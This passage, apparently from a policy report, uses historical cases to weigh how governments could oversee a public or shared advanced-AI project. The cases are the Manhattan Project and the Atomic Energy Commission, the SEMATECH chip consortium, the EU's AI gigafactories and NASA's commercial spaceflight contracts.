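Congressman Engel, a member of the House subcommittee on military spending, came closest to using Congress's power. He asked to inspect the project in early 1944, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Engel told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The threat was serious because the House was to debate the department's request within days. Patterson, who said he did not know the nature of the project himself, recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing, roads and factories, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that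 congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to visit the main sites.

So even under extreme secrecy, the threat to make trouble over money produced some information, but it was financial. The complaints Patterson recorded were about waste and the cost of roads and houses. A legislator who didn't know that the factories handled radioactive material could not have asked whether they handled it safely.

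The officials had a strong wartime reason to hide the bomb from the enemy. Telling all of Congress would have raised the risk of a leak, and the project already had more than 1,500 leaks to investigate. The secrecy that came afterwards is harder to justify. Aftergood (2014) wrote that the project set the pattern for secret programmes during the Cold War and later, including hidden budgets and telling Congress as little as possible.

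### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

Nobody outside the Manhattan Project checked its safety. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a Library of Congress history, describes the project as "self-regulating". Private companies ran the sites under contract, the Army passed on what its scientists knew about the hazards, and the people doing the work had wide freedom in applying that advice.

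Congress kept this arrangement after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members took over the bomb factories in January 1947. The act made the commission responsible both for producing nuclear weapons and for protecting people from the dangers of producing them. The commission could set whatever safety standards it considered necessary and judged for itself whether it was meeting them.

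The commission did ask for expert advice, and in 1948 one of its panels warned that continuing for decades to dispose of radioactive waste in tanks, in burial grounds and at sea would present "the gravest of problems". But the commission was free to ignore its advisers. When an outside safety board began work at the weapons sites four decades later, tanks there held millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste awaiting treatment.

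Congress oversaw the commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and sole responsibility for nuclear matters in Congress. The committee could demand answers from the commission and shape its budget. Its members knew far more than Engel had, but over time they became champions of commercial nuclear power, so they had less reason to punish the commission for putting growth first. In the leverage formula, p was low even though d and F were high.

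In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear power plants and told the commission to both help and regulate the new industry. Private plants needed a licence, while the government's weapons sites did not. At first the difference was small, because the same experts reviewed both kinds of reactor case by case. But licensing pushed the commission to write clear standards and hire more inspectors, and it gave the public the right to request hearings and comment on proposed rules. The government's own sites were not under that pressure, so the government came to hold private owners to stricter rules than it followed itself. The reactor experts accepted military reactors that relied on distance and air filters to protect the public, but later called for containment structures around commercial ones.

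The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission. *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992) reports that a new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over developing nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission became the safety regulator. The split removed the conflict of interest over commercial plants but did not guarantee a competent regulator. Rothwell writes that a fast-changing industry and a series of accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, overwhelmed the new commission's staff.

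The developer kept oversight of the weapons sites. Officials could defend this arrangement as long as the arms race made production urgent. By the late 1980s the race was slowing, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had frightened the public, and news of contamination at the American sites was coming out. Congress debated how much power to give an outside inspector. Opponents of full regulation warned that delays and costs in the name of safety could amount to "unilateral disarmament".

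Congress compromised in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, with five expert members. The board can investigate, issue subpoenas and hold public hearings, and it reports to Congress at least once a year. It cannot fine anyone or close a site. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the secretary of energy, who may reject it but must respond. According to the board's *Our Mission and History*, the secretary is still both operator and regulator of the sites.

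Offenhauer found that secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades. This is a good record for a body without enforcement powers, and much better than that of the commission's early advisers. But it may look better than it was, because a board that knows it can be refused has a reason to recommend only what the secretary is likely to accept, and a secretary can accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

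Self-inspection did not always lead to poor safety in government. The Navy's programme for nuclear-powered ships, which worked under the Atomic Energy Commission, had a strong safety culture, with written standards, rigorous testing and careful training. Offenhauer credits this to the demands of running reactors at sea and the leadership of Admiral Hyman Rickover. The Navy's crews lived beside the reactors, so it had its own reasons to make them safe. A developer of advanced AI would also have reasons to make its systems safe, but the worst harms could fall mostly on people outside the project.

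### Do public owners break more rules?

The nuclear weapons sites are an extreme case because they made a secret product during an arms race. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) studied ordinary public services, where hundreds of public and private owners do the same job under the same law. It compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The statistical models accounted for factors such as a facility's size, its past record, local incomes, the state and the year.

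| What Konisky and Teodoro compared | Public owners against similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | about 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violations | about 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | about 1% less likely | No |
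| A fine after an air violation | about 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | about 3% less likely | No |

These percentages are relative differences, and the absolute gaps are smaller. Only about 5% of the plants and hospitals had a serious air violation in a given year, and public ownership raised the chance by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to all types of facilities, public owners still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

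Their explanation follows the leverage formula, and both sides of it give a public body less reason to obey than a private firm. Obeying is harder because managers have to win political support for new spending, while a private firm can often raise its prices. The penalties are also weaker because a regulator can rarely shut down a public service, and a fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. A regulator could hardly shut down the US Navy for pollution, for example. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost its court battles over environmental objections to a dam, it went to Congress and got an exemption.

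By contrast, Earnhart and Jacobson found in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that government-owned wastewater plants mostly responded more strongly to inspections and penalties than private ones. Government plants that were not municipal treatment works also had fewer violations. Managers may care about their reputation or the public even when a fine would not hurt them.

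The mechanism is the most useful part of Konisky and Teodoro's work for AI. A national AI project would probably have plenty of money, so paying for safety would be less of a problem than it is for a small town's waterworks. But it would have far stronger political protection and be at least as hard to close. Their data come from facilities that an outside agency was already inspecting against written standards, so we can't infer from them what happens when the developer writes the standards and does the inspecting. We also can't use a one-point difference in pollution violations to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

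Some people conclude from results like these that private owners are safer. Among studies of American nuclear plants, Hausman (2014), *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, best supports this view. From the late 1990s, many states let the market set the price of electricity, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not, so that nationwide trends would cancel out. Safety improved at the sold plants, as measured by emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. These plants also produced more electricity.

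Hausman thought the reason was money. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once it is built, so in a competitive market every day of shutdown loses the owner a large profit. Under the old system, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, which softened the loss. The new owners therefore had more reason to maintain their plants well.

The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two papers give good reason to doubt that the sales made the plants more dangerous, but weaker reason to think that they made them safer.

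Neither paper really tests public against private ownership. In the United States, a "public utility" is often a private company that serves the public at regulated prices, and most of the sellers were companies like this. The sales changed how owners earned their money, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected the plants before and after. Hausman says the result depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that the risk of a catastrophic accident cannot be measured directly. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skimp on repairs.

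An AI company loses money when its service fails or a customer's data leaks, so it has a private reason to prevent both. But if someone uses its model to plan an attack, the company may lose nothing in the short run. Hausman's mechanism would protect the public from such misuse only if someone could order the model off the market.

### Proposals for a government-led AI project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, proposed that the government build advanced AI itself. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad powers to sign multiyear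 contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the military's highest priority, which would require suppliers to fill its orders first.

Multiyear contracts and a top priority rating are meant to speed up the project, but they would also weaken oversight. Officials with multiyear contracts have less need to return to Congress, and the rating means the project must not be delayed. The commission's recommendation didn't require safety tests or outside inspection. It didn't call for a secret project either, but its comparison with the Manhattan Project could encourage secrecy.

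*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes the Apollo programme as the model instead. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that people will use AI only if they trust it, and that a secret military project would destroy that trust, concentrate power in a few hands and encourage China to race. Their open civilian programme would pay for safety research and rigorous testing, applications in health and education, new technical approaches, shared data and more electricity.

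Openness would help because researchers and journalists could raise alarms about an open programme, which they could hardly do with the Manhattan Project. But NASA kept the Phillips report from Congress even though Apollo was an open, civilian programme, so openness does not ensure that legislators see the particular document they need. Chessen and Martell also describe future models as national assets that the government must protect from theft. The case for guarding models grows stronger as they become more capable, so a project that began as openly as Apollo could become as secret as the Manhattan Project.

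Money is another difficulty. Chessen and Martell estimate that either historical project cost about 0.4% of the American economy per year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The four biggest private spenders plan to spend more than seven times that in 2026. A public project of Apollo's size would be very large by government standards and might still not outspend them.

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal propose a broader plan they call "public AI". The government would own and run some data centres, data and models, alongside private ones. It would also regulate private AI companies much as it regulates electricity or railways, to encourage competition and prevent abuses of power.

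Sitaraman and Pascal put great weight on hiring public employees to build AI. They argue that governments that contract everything out come to depend on consultants and lose the ability to judge what they are buying, whereas public employees who build AI systems could also evaluate private ones. Unlike a contract with a single company, this would strengthen the government's position, because officials who can build a model are harder to mislead and need the company less. But the government would be regulating an industry in which it also competes, and its own models would need inspection as much as private ones.

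For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), Anderson-Samways and Delaney brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy for a three-hour workshop. The participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States built one by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government could decide when to start and stop development and received the finished model to use as it chose, so even strict regulation was not enough on its own.

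The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% interval running from 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. They split the 34% among five kinds of project:

| Form of government-led project | Chance |
|---|---|
| A consortium of laboratories under government leadership | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government nationalises midway | 4% |
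| A company that the government compels by law | 3% |

If a government-led project succeeded, the participants on average put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it at 46%. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16% chance that the first system would be under military or intelligence control. Anyone worried about secrecy should give that number some weight, but it is a rough guess by eleven people. Discussion barely changed their initial estimates, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney took as a sign that the uncertainty is hard to resolve.

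The participants had also seen data on 35 past American innovations. Governments led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of past advances in AI, so the forecast depends a lot on whether one expects AI to develop like the megaprojects or like earlier AI. Participants gave higher estimates because of concern about China, and lower ones because of tight public budgets and the possibility that AI would advance too fast for the government to react.

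Private contractors would do much of the work in the two most likely kinds of project, as they did in the Manhattan Project and have done at the weapons sites ever since. A legislature would then have to oversee both a secretive agency and companies with trade secrets. Congress learned during Apollo how easily it can miss a problem when an agency and its contractors share the work.

### Building an inspector into a public project

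Supporters of a public project can reply that Congress chose self-inspection and later changed its mind, giving commercial reactors a separate regulator in 1974 and the weapons sites an outside board in 1988. Congress could create a public AI developer and its independent inspector in the same law.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further and proposes that other governments provide the check. The United States would build AGI with other democracies, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. It would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. But decisions on releasing a model, or on the values to train into it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's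 data centres. If the technology allowed, each country would hold part of the encrypted model, so that no single government could take it.

The partners could hold the project to account because they could refuse to release a model. Forethought acknowledges that involving more governments would add bureaucracy, might slow the project, and would create more places from which someone could steal the model. It favours the arrangement only tentatively, and worries that any central project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The partners would also own shares in the project and benefit from its success, which might make them as indulgent as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was.

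A purely American project could have an inspector with the power to stop work, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or one with the power to demand an answer, like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The stronger inspector would face the objection that it delays work vital to national security. Even the safety board has made this objection, telling Congress that legislators had been right not to make it a regulator because outside regulation of the weapons programme could cause harmful delays.

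The objection will be strongest when inspection matters most. Congress gave the weapons sites an outside inspector only when the arms race was winding down, after four decades of waste and contamination. A government that started an AI project to beat China would be under the same pressure from its first day. Supporters who want independent inspection would need to write it into the founding law and give the inspectors security clearances, a right to see every test result and a duty to report to Congress. Without such a law, the officials running the project could decide, as Patterson did, how much would satisfy a legislator for the time being.

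## Shared funding: the SEMATECH chip consortium

American chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987, and the federal government helped fund it until 1996. The government paid half the cost and let the companies direct the research, whereas it had run the atomic bomb project itself. Its funding gave officials regular information and some say over planning, but little power to overrule the companies. It also gave Congress a way to press for less toxic chipmaking when labour and environmental groups asked for it.

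American firms led the world in semiconductors, the chips inside electronic products, until the early 1980s, but then lost ground to Japanese companies. A Pentagon task force compared 25 kinds of chips and processes and found Japanese companies ahead in 12, American companies ahead in 5 and the two level in 8. Its members feared that American weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, joined the consortium, and in December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to take part. This account comes from *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), the first of the yearly reviews that the House science committee requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

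### The 50% rule

Starting in fiscal 1988, Congress gave SEMATECH $100 million a year through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funding agency. By law, federal, state and local governments together could not pay more than half the cost of the consortium's research in any year. Member companies paid dues based on their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year. Before each federal payment, SEMATECH's accountant had to certify how much the members had put in. By July 1989 the members had paid about $143 million and DARPA $142 million. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) reported totals of $848 million from the government and $863 million from members, a public share of 49.6%.

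The rule gave the public some protection, because companies spending their own money have a reason to spend it well. But it also made a company's threat to leave more powerful than the government's. Suppose the public share is at its limit and a company that pays $10 million a year leaves. Unless other members make up the difference, the government has to cut its own payment by $10 million too, and the consortium loses $20 million. If the government withdraws $10 million, the consortium loses only $10 million. Members had committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving, which softened the threat, but LSI Logic and Micron still left in 1992.

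### What the government could demand

The terms of the grant, now in the United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), left the companies in charge. The defense secretary "shall make grants" to SEMATECH, so the department could not simply stop funding it. SEMATECH had to write a yearly operating plan "in consultation with" the department and let the department use the consortium's technology on the same terms as a member. Congress exempted the arrangement from federal contracting rules, and exempted technical information that SEMATECH shared in confidence from freedom-of-information requests.

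Congress deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change SEMATECH's research programme so that industry would lead it, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). The legislators who negotiated the law wanted the government to have an important voice while SEMATECH kept a reasonable degree of freedom. GAO approved, arguing that companies know best what research they need to compete. That argument is much weaker for safety, because dangerous products often harm people other than their makers.

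DARPA had the most influence before it paid anything, because the first grant could not go out until the two sides had signed an agreement. In the spring of 1988, DARPA objected that the goals and milestones in SEMATECH's plan were too vague and that the companies meant to spend more than 80% of the budget inside the consortium, largely on a factory for testing new methods. DARPA signed in May, after SEMATECH promised a detailed plan and agreed to spend at least 20% on outside work with equipment makers, universities and federal laboratories.

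The objection was sound. GAO later concluded that the original plan had focused too little on American equipment makers, which were quickly losing customers to Japan. By 1991 SEMATECH was spending about 48% of its budget outside the consortium, though DARPA was only partly responsible. The bigger shift came in 1989, after an internal study found that SEMATECH's own members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers.

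Once the grants began, DARPA mostly monitored SEMATECH. Its programme manager had a non-voting seat on SEMATECH's board and a seat on its technical advisory board, and the agency approved the yearly plans. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had improved the planning without micromanaging, and GAO also thought that DARPA's oversight had helped. DARPA's restraint may have been wise, but SEMATECH's praise for it is weak evidence of what would have happened in a serious disagreement.

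In 1992, DARPA proposed cutting the grant to $80 million for fiscal 1993 and, from the following year, spending the money on projects it chose, some of which might be SEMATECH's. But the armed services committees of both chambers and the House Appropriations Committee recommended another $100 million. SEMATECH's managers could see that DARPA's threat to withdraw funding had little force as long as Congress was willing to overrule it. GAO pointed out that nobody had set criteria for ending the grants.

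Congress had also created an advisory council of five senior officials and seven leaders from business and technology to comment on SEMATECH's goals and report every year. Nearly two years later the council had never met, because the defense secretary had not sent the president the seven outside names. Defense officials said they had worried about duplicating another committee on chips. A Commerce Department official still wrote a first annual report, which came out in the council's name in May 1989 and recommended another $100 million. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress* recommended the same amount for 1991. Congress replaced the council in 1993. The new body's *First Annual Report* (1996) is dated September 1996, the last month of the fiscal year in which SEMATECH received its final federal grant.

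The financial checks worked much better. An independent accountant examined SEMATECH's use of federal money each year and reported to the defense secretary and to GAO, which commented on the results to Congress. GAO was satisfied that SEMATECH had spent public funds appropriately. The funder's rights were strongest where they concerned money, as one would expect from Bovens's account of accountability. Nobody had a comparable duty to check whether the consortium was making chip factories safer for their workers.

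### The campaign for a cleaner chip

Chipmaking needed acids, solvents and toxic gases such as phosphine. The historian Adam Quinn wrote in Time that by 1984 Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, had 20 sites on the federal list of toxic waste clean-ups, 16 of them from computer manufacturing. *High-Risk High-Tech* (Paterson, 1993) described a preliminary Johns Hopkins University report that found a high rate of miscarriages among IBM chip workers, as an earlier study had among workers at a Digital factory. Most production workers were women, many of them women of colour. The advisory council had no seats reserved for workers or people who lived near the factories.

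The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, saw the federal grant as a way to influence SEMATECH. The consortium needed Congress to renew its funding in 1992, and the campaign wanted legislators to make the environment an explicit goal with its own line in SEMATECH's budget. The coalition had no similar way to influence the fourteen companies' private research spending. It had little influence in Congress either, but SEMATECH might need its support there because LSI Logic was leaving and there were rumours that two other members might follow.

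The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* (January 1992) recounts the exchanges that followed. In August 1991 the campaign asked SEMATECH which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them, but got no answer. In September, after a local organiser criticised SEMATECH in the press, the consortium wrote that it would not continue the dialogue. In November the campaign published its letters to two influential members of Congress. On the same day SEMATECH wrote that it remained "open to constructive dialogue", though it still had not sent a list of the substances. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it suggests that the consortium cared more about Congress than about the campaign.

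SEMATECH said it already did a great deal. It had shown how to clean and reuse acid, and had replaced arsine, a poisonous gas, with solid arsenic in some uses. Rand Wilson, the campaign's coordinator, called the arsenic change an important achievement but wanted chips made without any toxic materials.

The campaign lobbied Ron Dellums, a Democratic congressman from California, and won later in 1992. According to Paterson, Congress authorised $10 million within SEMATECH's budget, about 5% of a year's spending, for research on an environmentally harmless chip, and required SEMATECH to consult environmental and labour groups on how to spend the money.

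SEMATECH later described the demand as weaker. It said the House Armed Services Committee recommended specific sums for environmentally sound manufacturing in conference committee reports in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and that these recommendations did not have the force of statute. The permanent law on SEMATECH contains no environmental requirement, which supports this account, but yearly defence laws include many provisions that never enter the permanent code. SEMATECH says it still reported its environmental, safety and health spending to DARPA every year and exceeded the recommended sums in all three years, at times by more than double.

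The recommendations could have been effective without being law. On the leverage test, a $10 million measure was worth accepting if refusing it carried more than a one-in-ten chance of losing the $100 million grant. But pressure alone does not easily explain why SEMATECH spent twice the recommended sum. The extra spending suggests that it wanted to do much of this work anyway, or that it counted as environmental some projects it would have paid for in any case. Reusing acid, for example, also reduces how much a factory has to buy. The spending figures are SEMATECH's own, and they don't show how many workers avoided exposure.

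Outside its own laboratories, SEMATECH worked with the industry's trade association to draw up a 15-year plan covering worker protection, equipment design, chemicals, emissions, and energy and water. Labour and environmental organisations and members of Congress reviewed the draft, whereas in 1991 the consortium would not even send a list. SEMATECH also helped write common safety guidelines for companies that supply chipmaking equipment. In 1996 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and an industry research body jointly founded a $10 million university centre for cleaner chipmaking, according to NSF's *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996).

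Quinn takes a much darker view of the period. Labour, health and environmental groups had demanded that companies use only adequately tested chemicals and redirect research money so that chips became safer as quickly as they became faster. They also wanted elected safety committees in the factories. Quinn writes that these calls "went for naught" because the industry left safety policy to corporate managers and resisted unions.

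Both accounts can be right. Quinn judges the whole industry and does not discuss SEMATECH's budget. The consortium could develop a cleaner process, but each member decided whether to install it, and the public grant gave Congress no say over the members' factories. A government that shares the cost of AI safety research would face the same limit. It could insist that a joint laboratory develop better tests, but the companies could still release their own models without using them.

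Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* presents SEMATECH as the model for the law's new research consortium. In 2023 Wilson, by then a spokesman for a coalition of labour and environmental groups, was still asking for research on safer technologies, now to be funded from the new subsidies (Sierra Club, 2023). One of the early contracts, with Polar Semiconductor, disappointed the coalition. Sierra Club's *CHIPS Act Contract with Polar Semiconductor Fails Workers and the Environment* (2024) reported that the contract appeared to have no penalties for missing health, safety and environmental goals, although Polar had agreed not to buy back its own shares for five years.

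### Why SEMATECH could give up the money

In July 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal funding. American chipmakers had regained the largest share of the world market in 1992, and the emergency that had led them to seek federal help was over. Congress made its last appropriation, $50 million, late in fiscal 1996.

Federal oversight ended with the grants. SEMATECH told the Defense Department that GAO and other federal agencies could no longer audit it, and that the government's rules for grant recipients no longer applied. It would keep the equipment it had bought with mixed public and private money. But it suggested that DARPA stay on the board as a non-voting observer and that the two sides review their plans together each year. In December 1995, before it approved the last $50 million, Congress had already ended GAO's duty to check the outside auditor's reports. SEMATECH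 still listed safety and the environment among its objectives, but it no longer depended on a committee that could ask how much it spent on them.

SEMATECH's stated purpose also changed between 1993 and February 1996, from keeping the United States number one in semiconductors to creating "shared competitive advantage" for its members.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow suggest why the members could do without the grant. They tested two ideas about what the consortium did. Companies tend to spend too little on research that their rivals can copy, so SEMATECH may have committed its members to spending more. If so, their research spending should have risen, and there was a good argument for a subsidy. Alternatively, SEMATECH may have let members share research that each had been paying for separately. In that case their spending should have fallen,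 and they would have had a reason to cooperate without public money.

Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, three times the federal grant. Members may still have done as much useful research, since joining helped them avoid duplicating work. The estimate is uncertain because there were few companies to compare and the members were among the largest, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

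If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens the government's bargaining position. Companies that save $300 million a year by cooperating will not leave the consortium because they lose $100 million, and in 1994 they voted to give up the grant. SEMATECH told the Pentagon that the government had received more than $34.7 billion in tax from member companies in return for its investment. That figure includes all the tax the companies paid, even what they would have paid without SEMATECH, so it is not evidence of what the grant achieved.

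Public money could have been crucial at the start, when the companies had not yet learned to trust each other, but replaceable a few years later. A government that wants lasting safety commitments from a shared project should therefore write them into the founding agreement, as DARPA did with the 20% for outside work, and keep them binding after the grant ends. For example, Congress could have let SEMATECH keep its equipment only if it continued to publish its safety spending.

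### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union is trying to share the cost of AI computing with private companies. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reported that the EU hopes to combine more than €10 billion of public money with another €20 billion from private investors. The public share would be about a third, compared with half for SEMATECH.

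Most of the public money is not yet guaranteed. Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU had committed only about €1 billion and that the chips would still be American. A further €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for the years after 2027.

The EU chose to promise to buy computing time from the AI gigafactories once they are running, instead of paying part of the construction cost directly, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU's purchases are capped at the equivalent of 17% of the cost of a centre's computing equipment, and participating member states must at least match them. The private partners must raise the money for construction, which the European Commission estimates will cost €4 billion to €5 billion or more per centre.

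The public buyers would therefore still have payments they could withhold when a centre opened, unlike a government that has paid for the building in advance. But the tender offers operators "exceptional revenue predictability" so that they can raise private finance. The safer that revenue is, the less the buyers can threaten to withhold it over anything the contract does not cover.

The published conditions mostly concern European independence. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) lists a majority-ownership rule for the consortia, a ban on "high-risk vendors" in the supply chain, and the transfer of the EU's computing time to European start-ups. Bidders must show that they have customers and, if they depend on a few large ones, explain how they will find others. The ban on risky suppliers is a security measure, but none of the conditions requires testing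 a model before release. The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI developers whether or not they use a gigafactory.

The largest users may escape even the independence conditions. The tender lets global technology companies act as main customers, keep control of the capacity they rent, and offer services that "may not be subject" to the sovereignty rules. A developer could train a powerful model in a centre that exists partly because of public money without taking on any extra obligations to the public. The EU could attach safety terms to the computing time it buys, for example by requiring start-ups that use it to share their test results. Those terms would not cover the rest of the centre unless the EU also wrote them into the operators' contracts.

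The EU is in a weak position to demand that. By October it had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). SEMATECH's companies went to Washington because they feared for their industry, whereas the EU has to attract investors, and every extra condition gives them another reason to build elsewhere.

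## Paying for results: private spaceflight

The European Union's promise to buy computing time from centres that others build resembles the way NASA has bought trips to the International Space Station since 2006. Private companies design, own and operate the spacecraft, and NASA pays them fixed sums when they reach agreed results. Paying this way should help a buyer insist on safety. NASA did get extra tests from SpaceX, a young company that badly needed the money. But in 2024 NASA launched two astronauts in a Boeing capsule that it did not understand well enough.

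### From cost-plus contracts to milestones

Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays a company's expenses plus a fee and directs the work in detail. NASA bought its Apollo spacecraft largely this way. Its engineers could inspect any part of a design and order changes, but NASA also paid for cost overruns, so companies had little reason to keep costs down. Under a milestone contract, the two sides agree in advance on a price for each result, and the company pays for any overrun.

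*Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of its cargo programme, traces the change to Michael Griffin, who became head of the agency in 2005. Griffin set aside $500 million over five years for companies to develop spacecraft that could supply the space station after the shuttle retired, and insisted that they invest their own money too. NASA hired a venture capitalist, who told its engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered more than its technical ability.

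In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded four years earlier, and Rocketplane Kistler. The early milestones in their agreements included proof of private financing. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough money, and NASA ended its agreement with the company in October 2007 after paying $32.1 million of a planned $206 million. NASA used the rest to bring in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX's cargo capsule, Dragon, reached the station in May 2012, and Orbital's followed in 2013.

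NASA then used fixed-price contracts for crew flights. In 2014 it signed contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of an audit by the agency's inspector general. The two contracts have since grown to a total of more than $8 billion.

| What the government paid for | SpaceX | Other company |
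|---|---|---|
| Developing cargo spacecraft and rockets | $396 million | $425 million (Orbital) |
| Cargo flights ordered in 2008 | $1.6 billion for 12 | $1.9 billion for 8 (Orbital) |
| Developing crew capsules, 2012 agreements | $440 million | $460 million (Boeing) |
| Crew contracts of 2014, original value | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion (Boeing) |

SpaceX put $454 million of its own money into developing its cargo system, or 53% of the cost, and Orbital put $590 million into its system, or 58%. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on its crew contract, according to New Space Economy.

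Hackler reports that SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $400 million. NASA's cost model predicted that a project run in NASA's usual way would cost between $443 million and about $4 billion, so the saving could have been anywhere from 10% to 90%.

### Who depended on whom

SpaceX badly needed NASA in 2008. The first three launches of its small Falcon 1 rocket had failed. Musk later said the company had virtually no money left and a fourth failure would have finished it, according to Republic World (2021). The fourth launch succeeded in September, but NDTV reports that late in the year SpaceX still did not have enough money to pay its employees. On 23 December NASA ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, with options that could raise the total to $3.1 billion, according to SatNews' *Billions Of Bucks For SpaceX + Orbital From NASA For ISS Services* (2008).

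In the leverage formula, F was larger than everything SpaceX had and R was close to zero, so NASA could have obtained almost any safety measure the company could carry out. But NASA was also taking a risk, because the Falcon 9, the rocket meant to carry the cargo, did not fly until June 2010. A NASA official told National Geographic (*How SpaceX became NASA’s go-to ride*) that the agency had awarded the contracts earlier than it normally would because it realised it needed the service.

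NASA's dependence on the cargo companies then grew. In 2010 President Obama cancelled the agency's own programme to replace the shuttle, which made its last flight in July 2011. In spring 2011 NASA told Congress that it needed the companies to succeed, and Hackler writes that they had become "too important to fail".

SpaceX's final demonstration flight, planned for September 2009, slipped by more than two and a half years, and the company feared that NASA would end the agreement. NASA decided to continue as long as SpaceX was making technical progress, partly because new rockets are usually about that late. This was good for safety, since a company that expects to lose its contract over a delay has a reason to skip tests.

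### Where NASA could say no

NASA paid for the cargo development through Space Act agreements. Its lawyers reasoned that NASA was encouraging a new industry rather than buying something for itself, so the government's purchasing rules did not apply. In exchange, NASA could not impose detailed requirements. It asked for the ability to deliver 8,400 kilograms a year and left the size of the spacecraft, the number of flights and the launch site to the companies. Docking with the station had to be optional, because the station's strict rules for visiting spacecraft would have amounted to a detailed requirement.

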